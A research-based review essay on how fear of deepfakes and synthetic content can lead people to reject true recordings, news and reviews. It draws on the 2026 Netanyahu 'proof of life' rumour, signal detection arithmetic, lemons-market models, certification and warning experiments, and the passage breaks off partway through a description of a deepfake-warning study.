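# When distrust of synthetic content makes people discard true information

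## Two mistakes readers can make about what is real

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Much of it deceives nobody. Deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings that show a person saying or doing something they did not, cause the most alarm. They harm people directly when someone believes one and acts on it. They can also do harm indirectly, because people who have heard that fakes are everywhere may start to disbelieve true recordings, news reports and product reviews. Psychologists, economists and media researchers have studied both harms. Whether the indirect harm can exceed the direct harm depends partly on evidence and partly on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

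Both harms appeared in a single rumour in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On 12 March Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, spoke to reporters by video link in his first press conference since the attack on Iran. In one frame his right hand seemed to have six fingers, a flaw once typical of AI images, and social media users concluded that the broadcast was fake and he was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, checked the footage for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found five fingers on each hand. A trick of light had probably made part of his palm look like a sixth. The correction did not spread widely, while one six-finger post had nearly five million views, according to Chopra (2026) in *What's real anymore?*, a report for the news agency AFP.

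On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a Jerusalem coffee shop, showing both hands. Doubters replied that his coffee should have spilled and that the cup stayed full after a large sip. According to the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, the chatbot Grok had wrongly labelled genuine footage of him as AI-generated. Chopra reported that one detection tool rated the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools gave the opposite result. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though the count includes people mocking the idea as well as people who believed it.

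Fakes also fed the rumour that Netanyahu was dead. A video posted on 11 March showed a man resembling him lying on a mound of rubble, beside two workers who seemed to melt into each other and a third who vanished. The two mistakes reinforced each other here, because anyone who rejected the real broadcast in the belief that Netanyahu was dead had also accepted something false.

A reader can make a mistake about an item by believing a fake or by rejecting something true. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake product reviews on Amazon, the economists Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) name the effects of each mistake. The misinformation effect is the harm that results when people believe something false and act on it. The mistrust effect is the change in people's choices and welfare that comes from believing fakes are common, and it extends to genuine items. Gandhi and colleagues point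 out that it can occur even in a market where no seller has bought a fake review, as long as buyers think some might have. Mistrust also does some good, because wary shoppers avoid some bad products with bought positive reviews. But in the longer run, by the argument economists call the market for lemons, it could drive out honest producers.

### Discernment and response bias

Someone may believe fewer fakes without getting better at telling them from true items. Discernment is how much more often a person accepts true items than false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject items, regardless of whether they are true.

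Suppose a reader sees 100 videos, 90 of them real and 10 fake. She accepts 80% of the real ones and 40% of the fakes, so her discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 40 points. After a run of frightening stories about deepfakes, she accepts 60% of the real ones and 20% of the fakes, so her discernment is still 40 points.

| | Before the scare | After the scare |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos accepted (of 90) | 72 | 54 |
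| Real videos rejected | 18 | 36 |
| Fakes believed (of 10) | 4 | 2 |
| Fakes rejected | 6 | 8 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 78 | 62 |

She now believes half as many fakes, which a campaign against deepfakes could report as a success. But she also rejects twice as many real videos, and because she sees many more real videos than fakes, her correct judgments fall by 16. Only her response bias has changed. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell real from fake and how inclined they are to accept what they see. Her sensitivity, d′, is about 1.09 both before and after, while her bias, c, goes from −0.29 (inclined to accept) to +0.29 (inclined to reject).

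An acceptance rate for fakes alone can't separate the two quantities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. This is good evidence that people often make the first mistake. But listeners who accept 80% of synthetic voices might accept 82% of real ones, which would make their discernment negligible, or 99%, which would make it modest.

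Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardised difference of 1.12), but they also doubted true items somewhat more than they believed false ones (a standardised difference of 0.32). Pfänder and Altay call this second gap skepticism bias and compute it as the error on true items minus the error on false ones. On this measure, the reader in the example goes from −20 points to +20.

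The average skepticism came from news that clashed with participants' politics, and there was no sign of it for news that agreed with their politics. Most of the false items also came from fact-checking sites, which choose what to check. In three papers that instead took headlines from news outlets as they appeared, participants were worse at telling true news from false and leaned towards credulity. The conclusion that people are already too skeptical is therefore fair for well-known falsehoods but doubtful for new material, which is what most people are looking at when a video starts to spread.

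The pattern in the table does occur in practice, but it isn't inevitable. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. In the first two countries, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims, though the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed American adults on the persuasion tactics common in false claims and reminded them that persuasion doesn't prove a claim false. Discernment improved on unfamiliar claims (by 0.42 on a seven-point scale), and belief in true claims did not change. Averaged over all claims, the gain in discernment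 was not statistically significant.

### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of items a person meets that are in fact false. In the example it is 10%, and this is what makes the scare so expensive. If a share *b* of the videos is fake, and the reader accepts a fraction *t* of the real ones and *f* of the fakes, then her share of correct judgments is

(1 − *b*) × *t* + *b* × (1 − *f*).

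When *t* and *f* both fall by 20 points, the total changes by 20 × (2*b* − 1) points. That is a loss of 16 at a base rate of 10% and no change at 50%. At 80% it becomes a gain of 12. The same fright, with the same discernment, does damage in one setting and good in another. (The sum counts both mistakes as equally bad. Giving them different weights moves the break-even point, sometimes a long way.)

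Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated people who get 5% of their news from unreliable sources and accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of unreliable ones. The score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of unreliable items accepted, as a share of all news. In their simulations, raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point improved the score as much as eliminating belief in misinformation. Calculating directly from their formula puts the equivalent increase closer to 1.6 points (5% × 30 ÷ 95%), which is still small.

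The 5% figure is the weak spot. It comes from studies, nearly all of them in the United States and Europe, that classify whole news outlets as reliable or not. It leaves out memes, group chats and individuals' own posts, so it would not have counted the six-finger posts. Acerbi and colleagues also concede that their model does not account for a rare falsehood that does extraordinary damage.

Nobody has a good figure for what share of the videos people now see are fake, and the available numbers tend to measure something else. AFP's fact-checkers published more than 500 debunks in the first weeks of the Iran war, and Chopra reports that between a fifth and a quarter involved AI. That is a share of debunked falsehoods and excludes true items. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, found AI labels on an average of 9% of the posts it collected using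 keywords tied to systemic risks. But the true share of AI content on the platforms is unknown, and content made with AI need not be false. About a third of the study's generated or manipulated posts that did not qualify as deepfakes were graphics such as infographics and illustrations.

Laboratory results do not settle the matter, because the experimenter chooses what share of the items is false. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, randomly assigned people to see sets of political speeches in which either 20% or 80% were fabricated, without telling them which. Discernment, the ability to tell real speeches from fabricated ones, hardly differed between the two groups. This suggests that a measurement of discernment carries over from one mix to another. But the number of true items people wrongly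 discard depends on the mix, so a study with half or more of its items false will understate how many they would discard where fakes are rare.

### Warranted caution and excessive distrust

Distrust is warranted when a person's beliefs match the true share of fakes, and excessive when they overestimate it. Before the scare, 24 videos look fake to the reader in the earlier example, but 18 of them are real. A video that looks fake to her is therefore real three times out of four. If she treats her impression as evidence rather than proof, she can accurately conclude that such a video is probably real, with some doubt.

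Now suppose she comes to think that half of all videos are fake, and nothing else changes. Real videos look fake to her 20% of the time and fakes do 60% of the time, so she should now give a video that looks fake only a one in four chance of being real, which reverses her earlier conclusion. With her level of skill, the conclusion changes at an estimate of 25% fake. Below that, she should lean towards believing even the videos that look fake to her, and above it she should lean towards doubting them. A scare that raised her estimate from 2% to the true 10% would make her beliefs more accurate, but it would not justify rejecting any video outright.

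Amazon shoppers seem to have reasonable beliefs about how common fake reviews are but do poorly at picking out the products that use them, according to survey experiments by Gandhi and colleagues that paid people for accuracy. With video, people may also misjudge how common fakes are, because the stories they hear about fakes are not representative of the videos they see.

### Rejecting, suspending judgment and checking

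The example forces the reader to accept or reject, but real people can also suspend judgment. Someone who rejects a video concludes that it is fake, while someone who suspends judgment concludes nothing and so gains neither a false belief nor a true one. Groh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a deepfake of Barack Obama left viewers uncertain more often than it misled them. Rating scales tend to blur the distinction, since people may give a true headline a low score because they think it is false or because they are unsure. Pfänder and Altay compared yes-or-no questions with graded ones and concluded that the skepticism bias in their data is partly misclassification and partly a matter of confidence.

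Some researchers recommend a form of suspended judgment as the default. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told AFP that people should treat photos, video and audio like hearsay. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) quotes the philosopher Don Fallis, who argues that simply believing that what a video depicts took place may become "epistemically irresponsible" as the technology improves. Neither is advising people to reject such content. Hearsay is still some evidence, and a sensible person who hears an important rumour checks with someone else.

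That third option, checking, worked in the Netanyahu case, though the software helped little. One forensic firm found no sign of manipulation in the café video, and two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results from the footage they analysed. Ordinary corroboration settled the question. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero matched beams and shelves in the video to footage of the interior from September 2025, and the shop's terminal showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as claimed. Goldstein and Lohn recommend teaching this habit of leaving an item to see what reliable sources report about it, which educators call lateral reading.

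Checking takes time, and most people will do it for very few of the things they see. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," Alberto Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026). Distrust therefore does little harm to someone who can confirm a doubtful item in a minute, but someone who can't will either reject the item or leave it unresolved. A person scrolling on a phone can lose far more true information this way than a newsroom with the same degree of doubt.

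### Whose welfare, compared with what

A claim that mistrust does more harm than misinformation is incomplete unless it specifies who is harmed and what the alternative is. Economists often use consumer welfare, the value people get from their choices minus what they pay. Gandhi and colleagues measure this for shoppers, and separately track the profits of honest and dishonest sellers and the platform's revenue. These measures need not rise and fall together. News and video affect more groups, and the effects are harder to measure. Someone who wrongly dismisses a press conference may lose nothing personally, but the speaker loses a way to be believed and other voters bear the consequences.

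The choice of alternative matters as much. Gandhi and colleagues compare today's market with three others: one with no fake reviews and full trust; one where fakes persist but shoppers trust every rating, which isolates the effect of misinformation; and one where the fakes are gone but shoppers still suspect them, which isolates the effect of mistrust. Similarly, the harm from distrusting video looks large compared with a world without deepfakes, but may look small compared with a world full of deepfakes and trusting viewers. A platform deciding whether to warn its users can't choose a world without fakes, so the relevant comparison is between warned and unwarned users who see the same mixture of real and fake content.

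## How fakes could drive out honest information, according to economic theory

Someone who wrongly rejects a true report loses the information in it. Economic theory suggests that if enough readers turn away from true reports, the people who produce them may stop, which would also hurt readers who never doubted the reports. The argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about used cars.

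### Why good cars leave the market

Someone who has owned a car for a while has a fair idea whether it is good or a lemon, the American word for a bad car, but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. The owner of a good car can't get what it is worth and may prefer to keep it. Each good car kept off the market lowers the average quality and therefore the price, so the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

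Akerlof uses a small model to show that trade can stop completely. Car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its present owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars have quality *p* or less will sell. The average car on sale then has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. At a price of 2, every owner would sell, but buyers would pay only 1.50. At 1.50, owners of the best quarter of the cars won't sell, and buyers would pay only about 1.13. This goes on until nothing sells. If buyers could see quality (and had enough money), every car would change hands, with an average gain of half a unit. Akerlof counts this lost gain, "the loss incurred from driving legitimate business out of existence", as a cost of dishonesty on top of whatever cheated buyers lose.

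The market would survive with different numbers. For example, if buyers valued cars at 2.5 times what owners did, the average car on offer at price *p* would be worth 1.25*p* to them. Akerlof also assumes that buyers know how many cars are lemons, so their distrust destroys the market even though it is fully warranted. His model needs a small extension to cover buyers who exaggerate the risk of getting a bad car.

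### Reports in place of cars

Suppose readers buy reports one at a time. A true report is worth 10 to a reader and costs 6 to produce, because someone has to find out the facts. A fabricated report is worth nothing and costs 1. Readers can't tell them apart, so they pay 10 times the share they believe to be true. Honest producers need at least 6, so they leave once readers think fewer than 60% of reports are true. Fabricators can cover their costs until that share falls below 10%.

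Now suppose that 80 of every 100 reports are true. Readers who know this pay 8, and honest producers make 2 on each report. Then a run of stories about fakes wrongly convinces readers that only half of all reports are true, and the price falls to 5. Honest producers would now lose 1 on each report, so they leave. Fabricators stay because they still make 4. Readers then find only fabrications on the market and conclude that they were right to worry.

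Certification can prevent this. If a certificate that fabricators can't obtain costs 2 per report, an honest producer spends 8, sells at 10 and stays in business. The last column of the table gives the reports' value to readers minus the cost of producing all of them.

| | Price | Honest producer's profit | Fabricator's profit | Total gain per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers believe 80% are true | 8 | 2 | 7 | 300 |
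| Readers believe 50% are true | 5 | −1 (leaves) | 4 | −20, then 0 |
| Honest producers certify | 10 if certified, otherwise 0 | 2 | −1 (leaves) | 160 |

Certification recovers only about half of the original gain. Certifying 80 reports that were already true costs 160, and the only saving is the 20 that fabricators used to spend. A market with certification is still far better than one with no true reports.

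Fakes could also drive out honest producers without a scare. Fabricators make 7 on a report and honest producers make 2, so more fabricators should enter the market. Once there are 54 fabricated reports for every 80 true ones, nearly three times as many fakes as before, readers who judge the share of fakes accurately will pay less than 6, which is too little for honest producers to stay. The scare had the same effect at once, with no increase in fakes.

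The example is more fragile than most real markets because all its honest producers have the same costs. Suppose instead that their costs are spread evenly between 2 and 8. When the price falls to 5, half of the 80 leave. That leaves 40 true reports and 20 fabricated ones, so 67% are true, which is more than readers feared. If readers notice, they will pay 6.67, some producers will come back, and the true share will climb back to 80%. A scare that pushes belief below 25% does permanent damage. So few honest producers then remain that the true share is even lower than readers believe, and the price keeps falling until they have all left. The market recovers from a moderate scare only if readers can find out how many reports are true. If they can't, that damage can be permanent too.

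### Where information differs from cars

Much information is free to the reader, so distrust can't lower its price. Producers earn money from attention, and platforms pay the same rate for it wherever it comes from. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but states that disclosure doesn't limit their reach or their eligibility to earn. As in the used-car market, good and bad items earn the same. But suspicion lowers a producer's income only if suspicious people stop watching, and many don't. The six-finger posts about Netanyahu presumably drew many of their views from doubters. When doubters keep watching, honest producers stay in business, but fewer people believe their work.

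Some honest suppliers also need no payment. A bystander who films an explosion on a phone spends almost nothing and will probably post the video whether or not strangers believe it. The lemons argument therefore applies best to information that is expensive to produce, such as investigative reporting or product testing.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model a market for free news in which producers publish truthful and untruthful items and earn money from visits. A share ω of readers can recognise lies and ignore them. The other readers can't, and the time they spend depends on the total amount of news, true or false. An untruthful item costs a fraction θ as much to produce as a truthful one. When both groups of readers value news equally, the condition for a market without lies is ω + θ > 1. If lies cost a sixth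 as much as the truth, as in the example above, more than five in six readers must be able to recognise lies to keep them out of the market.

Below that threshold, truth and lies coexist, and the mix is sensitive to the cost of lying. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrations assume a value for how strongly readers' time responds to the supply of news. With that value, if 60% of readers can spot lies, 59% of new items are lies when a lie costs 30% as much as the truth, and 86% are lies when it costs 20%. They think AI clearly lowers this relative cost, and they presume, with less certainty, that it also makes readers worse at spotting lies.

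Distrust plays no part in this, because readers who can't recognise lies never discount the news for the lies it might contain. Honest producers lose out to cheaper competition for attention. If a scare makes people value visits to news producers less, the formulas imply that its effect depends on which readers it reaches. When it affects only readers who can't spot lies, lying becomes less profitable and producers shift their effort towards the truth. Truthful output rises until the lies are gone, after which further wariness reduces both revenue and truthful output. When the scare puts off both groups equally, the share of lies stays the same and truthful output falls from the start. On this account, the worst kind of warning is one that reaches mainly people who were already careful.

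A temporary fall in output can also become permanent. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that producing information gets much more expensive as the existing stock shrinks, since reporters build on what others have found. If the stock drops far enough, it keeps falling towards zero, which they call information collapse. They have no data showing where that threshold lies. In their model, collapse can also happen without lies or distrust, when AI systems answer readers' questions and the readers stop visiting the producers.

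Mediocre content can crowd out good content by making it harder to find, even when consumers would trust the good content. Zijun Shi, Tianxin Zou and Yue Wu modelled this for creative work such as videos, according to the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators* (2026). Middling AI content clogs recommendation systems, so consumers struggle to find professionals' work and both groups lose. If the AI content becomes good enough, both can gain.

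A car buyer finds out fairly soon what he has bought, but someone who reads a report about a distant war may never find out whether it was true. This protects fabricators from the consequences of lying, and it means that readers who overestimate the number of fakes get little evidence to correct them.

Some models therefore treat trust as a stock that runs down and recovers slowly. Zhang and Zhang (2025) use such a model in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* and suggest that long-lasting pollution could leave a society stuck at a low level of trust. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) compares trust to a fishery, a shared resource that does not automatically recover from overuse. In Akerlof's market, by contrast, buyers would start paying more as soon as the lemons had gone. The fishery seems closer to how people treat news and would explain how mistrust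 could outlast the fakes that caused it. Neither paper measures how fast trust recovers.

### Reputation, certification and liability

Akerlof pointed out that markets develop institutions to deal with uncertain quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. If a branded product disappoints customers, they can retaliate by no longer buying the brand. He noticed that American chain restaurants were mostly on highways between cities, where customers were passing through and couldn't know the local restaurants. Readers similarly rely on well-known news outlets for subjects they know little about.

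In the example, reputation keeps a producer honest only if fabrication is likely enough to be exposed. A known honest producer sells each weekly report for 10 and makes a profit of 4. Fabricating one report would raise that week's profit to 9, a gain of 5. If the producer values each week's profit at 90% of the previous week's, all future profits are worth 36 today, and exposure would wipe them out. Honesty is therefore more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is above 5 in 36, or about 14%. The chance is easily that high for reports that readers can check against events, but not for reports that nobody can ever check.

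General mistrust weakens this incentive. If suspicion spreads to known outlets and readers will pay only 8 for their reports, the weekly profit falls to 2 and future profits are worth 18. The gain from fabricating one report is still 5, so the chance of exposure now has to be above 28% to deter fabrication. But suspicion may also send readers towards outlets they already trust. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, who leave reputation out of their model, cite field evidence that concern about AI misinformation lowers trust in news generally while raising demand for the most trusted sources. That would strengthen the incentive for those outlets but would not help a new honest producer without a reputation. Akerlof worried more generally that institutions of this kind concentrate power.

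Certification doesn't require a long history. Howell and Potgieter (2023), in *AI-generated lemons*, apply Akerlof's argument to scientific journals and social media, where they fear that large amounts of easily produced AI text will crowd out better work. They expect a credible signal that the creator is authentic to work better than trying to tell human text from machine text. Their argument is about institutions and includes no estimates. A verified human can also still write falsehoods, because the signal only shows who wrote something.

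A similar gap affects recordings. Cameras and editing tools can use a standard called C2PA to attach a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that a valid record can show how someone made a file but not whether the event in it happened. People also have to trust the certificate itself. In the worked example, a certified report costs 8, so honest producers need readers to believe that at least 80% of certified reports are true, up from 60% without certificates.

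Partial certification has a cost for people who don't have it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the credibility of political recordings using two quantities, the share π that are synthetic and the share *c* of genuine recordings that carry a signed record no fabricator can forge. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recording without such a record is genuine is

(1 − π)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *c*) + π].

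Suppose 20% of recordings are synthetic. If no recordings have signed records, an unsigned recording is genuine 80% of the time. That falls to 67% if half of genuine recordings are signed, and to 29% if nine in ten are. In that last case, readers would be right to doubt unsigned recordings, but they would also doubt a genuine one from a bystander with an old phone. Few recordings are signed at present, so the absence of a signed record should count for very little.

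It is getting harder to certify content as real from the file alone. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tested twenty deepfake detectors on ten image generators released over four years, and the best accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76%. The study also proposes a stricter test, which certifies an image as real only when no known generator can faithfully reproduce it. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, the number that could pass fell from 1,116 to at most 79 as new generators came out. Most of the others may well be real, but the test can't confirm it.

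Liability instead raises the fabricator's expected costs. Once fakes are gone and the price is back to 10, a returning fabricator would make 9, so the expected penalty has to exceed 9. If the authorities catch one fabrication in ten, the fine must be above 90. But courts and platforms make mistakes. If they wrongly punish one honest report in twenty, a fine of 90 costs honest producers an average of 4.5 per report, more than the 4 they earn. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) finds a related problem in a model of platforms that penalise creators for hiding their use of AI. Penalties high enough to stop all concealment can also drive away valuable AI-assisted work, so under some conditions an intermediate penalty is best for the platform.

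### When readers can check for themselves

Certificates and courts leave the checking to somebody else. In *Misinformation in Social Media*, Cisternas and Vásquez (2022) model a platform where users can check news items themselves, at a cost, when deciding whether to share them. Users benefit from sharing true items and lose from sharing fakes, and the loss is large for some users and small for others. Fabricators earn more when people share their work unchecked, so the amount of checking affects how many fakes they produce.

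Suppose sharing a true item is worth 10 to a user, and checking an item takes effort worth 4. A user who checks will share only true items, so if a fraction ψ of circulating items is false, checking brings an average benefit of 10 × (1 − ψ). That exceeds the effort only while ψ is below 60%. When fakes are rare, most users share without checking. As fakes become more common, more users check. Above 60%, nobody checks, because checking mostly turns up fakes. Users who don't much mind sharing a fake keep sharing without checking, and the others stop sharing altogether, even true items.

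Cisternas and Vásquez assume that users have accurate beliefs about ψ, but the same arithmetic applies when a scare makes users overestimate the share of fakes. If half of the items are false, checking yields an average gain of 1, but users who think 65% are false expect to lose 0.5 by checking, so they won't check. Someone who wants people to check what they see therefore has a reason not to exaggerate how many fakes there are.

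The same supply of fakes can lead to two different outcomes, depending on how users expect others to behave. Suppose 65% of new items are false. If nobody checks, 65% of circulating items are also false, and the benefit of checking is only 3.5, too little to justify it. If half of the users check and the other half share without checking, true items get passed on more often than false ones, and the false share of circulating items drops to 58%. The benefit of checking is then about 4.2, just enough to justify it. This second outcome is possible only if half of the users would lose less than about 6.9 from sharing a fake.

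Users who check improve the mix of content for everyone else but get no reward for it, so when anyone checks at all, there is generally too little checking. Zhang and Zhang reach the same conclusion in their model. More surprisingly, when several outcomes are possible, the one with the most fake production is best for users. Heavy checking reduces the share of fakes in circulation, so people become less wary and share more without checking, which rewards fabricators. The number of fakes produced is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

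In the model, making checking easier helps where most people already check or share freely, but it leaves more fakes in circulation in an intermediate outcome, where users are undecided between checking and sharing nothing. A filter that removes some fakes makes users trust the remaining items more, so the fakes that get through spread further, though users are still better off overall. This is a version of the implied truth effect, in which people believe unmarked items more when other items carry a warning. Certifying true items lowers trust in the rest, because a larger share of the uncertified items are then fake. Cisternas and Vásquez don't regard that as a reason to avoid certification, since their measure of welfare ignores the benefit of seeing certified items.

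In an extension, producers choose between costly truthful content and free fakes. Users who share without checking spread both kinds, but users who check spread only truthful content. Producing truthful content is therefore worthwhile only if the share of users who check is at least as large as the extra cost of producing it. If nobody checks, everybody produces fakes, and that outcome is always possible. It is similar to Akerlof's collapse, except that it happens because too few users check.

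### When fake reviews help buyers

In all of these models fakes make information worse, but in theory fake product reviews can make it better, because a seller who fakes praise also knows something about the product. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, analysed firms that post anonymous praise for their own products. If better firms post more of it, the forum becomes more informative to buyers. For example, if honest opinions would give two products 3 and 4 stars, and the worse firm adds 0.1 stars while the better one adds 0.5, the gap widens from 1 star to 1.4 and buyers can more easily see which product is better. If the worse firm adds a whole star and the better one adds nothing, the gap disappears.

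Which pattern occurs depends on whether firms with good or bad products gain more from extra praise, after subtracting what they paid for it. A good product might win repeat customers, which would make a first sale worth more to its maker. But a firm with a bad product may be more desperate. The theory allows either result, so only data on who buys fake reviews can show which one occurs in a given market.

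Even when buyers benefit, firms may not. Buyers expect some inflation and discount for it, so a firm that posts no fake praise looks worse than it is. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". If honest opinions are precise enough, all the firms, and society, would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. Like the owner of a good car, an honest firm suffers from buyers' general suspicion, but unlike the car owner, it can escape by cheating as much as everyone else.

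Dellarocas's argument leaves out shoppers who don't know that fake reviews exist. Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, divides shoppers into naive ones, who believe every review, and aware ones, who know how common fakes are and discount reviews accordingly. Genuine reviewers report the product's quality, while fake reviewers don't know it and only want a sale. If fake reviewers always gave top marks, aware shoppers would ignore top marks. So fake reviewers spread their scores between some threshold and the maximum, and give high scores more often because those work best on naive shoppers.

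Solving Knapp's equation for one case shows how much awareness reduces the effect of fake reviews. The case assumes that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 and that half of the reviews are fake. If half of the shoppers are naive, fake scores run from 76 to 100, and a fake review leads to a purchase 76% of the time. The figure would be 50% if every shopper knew that the review was fake and ignored it. If a campaign cuts the naive share to a quarter, fake scores start at 66 and lead to a purchase 66% of the time. With almost no naive shoppers left, they start at 59 and lead to a purchase 59% of the time.

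The campaign helps the naive shoppers it didn't reach, because the fake reviews they read are less extreme. Shoppers who were already aware lose, because they now have to doubt more true reviews. Before the campaign, fakes could be mixed in with the top 24% of genuine reviews, and afterwards with the top 34%. Knapp proves that total consumer surplus rises when nearly all shoppers are naive or nearly all are aware, and numerical results suggest that it generally rises in between.

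This is encouraging for awareness campaigns, but newly aware shoppers in the model learn the true share of fakes, so the result applies to accurate information about fakes, not to scares. The model also has no prices and no sellers who might leave, so it can't show the long-run loss that worried Akerlof. Gandhi and colleagues quantify some of these effects in their work on Amazon.

Knapp then lets genuine reviewers choose what to write, assuming they want to help shoppers. Someone who thinks a product deserves 95 knows that aware shoppers will doubt such a high score, so she gives the highest score that still looks credible. Naive shoppers then underrate the product, but the gain to aware shoppers is larger. Fake reviewers lower their scores too, because very high scores would now expose them. If all genuine reviewers behave like this, shoppers end up exactly as well off as if none of them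 were naive. The result requires fakes and naive shoppers to be fairly uncommon. When half of the reviews are fake, it holds only if fewer than about 17% of shoppers are naive.

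## Experiments that warn people about fakes

In theory, a scare about fakes can drive out honest producers or stop people from checking, but only if it changes how people judge what they see. Researchers have tested whether it does by warning some people about fakes and showing them the same material as an unwarned group. Evidence on how people judge news and videos without a warning makes the results easier to interpret.

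### How people judge without a warning

Pfänder and Altay found a slight average tendency to doubt true news more than to believe false news. They included only experiments with a neutral control condition, so this result describes people who had not just been warned or trained. Among the 42,074 participants for whom they had individual answers, about 59% leaned towards doubt, 35% towards belief and the rest neither way. About 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news.

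The lean towards doubt also depends on how researchers present the news. In standardised units, it was 0.23 for plain headlines, 0.45 for headlines with a picture, and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and a line of introduction, which is roughly how news looks on social media. The answer scale matters even more. The lean was 0.51 in experiments with a four-point scale, about 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers, and practically zero in those with a seven-point scale. Because it depends so heavily on the answer scale, the lean is weak evidence that the public is already too skeptical.

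The clearest evidence of excessive doubt about video concerns politics. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In one, participants scrolled through a news feed that could include an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination earlier that year. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the scandal deceived 42% of people who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it.

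The same people then tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Party loyalty affected their judgments of the real videos more than those of the deepfakes. Half of the Republicans but 20% of the Democrats accepted a genuine recording in which Barack Obama hinted to Russia's president at a deal after the election. For a genuine clip of Donald Trump urging COVID-19 precautions, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

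Participants seem to have relied heavily on whether an event was plausible. They did best on a deepfake in which Trump resigned before the election (89% correct) and worst on one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about a tax plan (21%). Judging by plausibility helps people spot outlandish fakes, but it also leads them to reject surprising truths. When Groh and colleagues reused these videos a few years later, their participants mistook the Obama recording for a fake more often than any other real video. News that contradicts what people expect is often the news they most need, so a rule of thumb that discards it is harmful even if it is right most of the time.

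People judge whether a speech is real by the speaker's voice and face as well as by the plausibility of the words. In their first experiment, Groh and colleagues presented the same political speeches in different forms, and accuracy rose from 57% for a written transcript to 86% for a video with sound. But how much the voice and face help depends on the technology. When the deepfakes used voices from a 2023 speech generator instead of voice actors, participants caught 72% of them, down from 83%.

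Groh and colleagues also found that people who saw more fakes were less likely to call a speech fake, whether it was real or fabricated. In their base-rate experiment with 1,006 participants, those who saw 16 fabrications among 20 speeches were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches than those who saw 4, and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes, so they hesitate to call most of what they see fake. If so, people's suspicion depends more on what they believe about fakes than on how many they see, and a warning acts directly on those beliefs.

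### A warning above a single video

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a warning about deepfakes in two online experiments with Americans in 2020. For the first, they hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They then trained face-swapping software on other footage of the same actor and laid the resulting face over his own. This gave them an original video and a deepfake with the same content.

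Half of the 1,396 participants saw the original video and half saw the deepfake. Some in each half also saw a warning above the clip. It reported that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say "things they've never said", but did not claim that this clip was fake. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that a computer had faked the video.

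The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the original. The difference between these increases is not statistically significant, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if warnings helped people tell real from fake. Unwarned participants could not tell the two videos apart either, and because the warning gave no clue about how to do so, it could only move everyone's ratings in the same direction.

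Viewers have no prior idea of what an invented politician would say, so the second experiment used a real one. In a 2002 debate in Massachusetts, the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. Ternovski and colleagues showed the genuine clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican, about half of whom also received the warning. The researchers made no deepfake of Romney, for ethical reasons. The warning raised the rating by 0.26 points.

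The shares of participants who gave each answer show the shift more plainly than the averages do.

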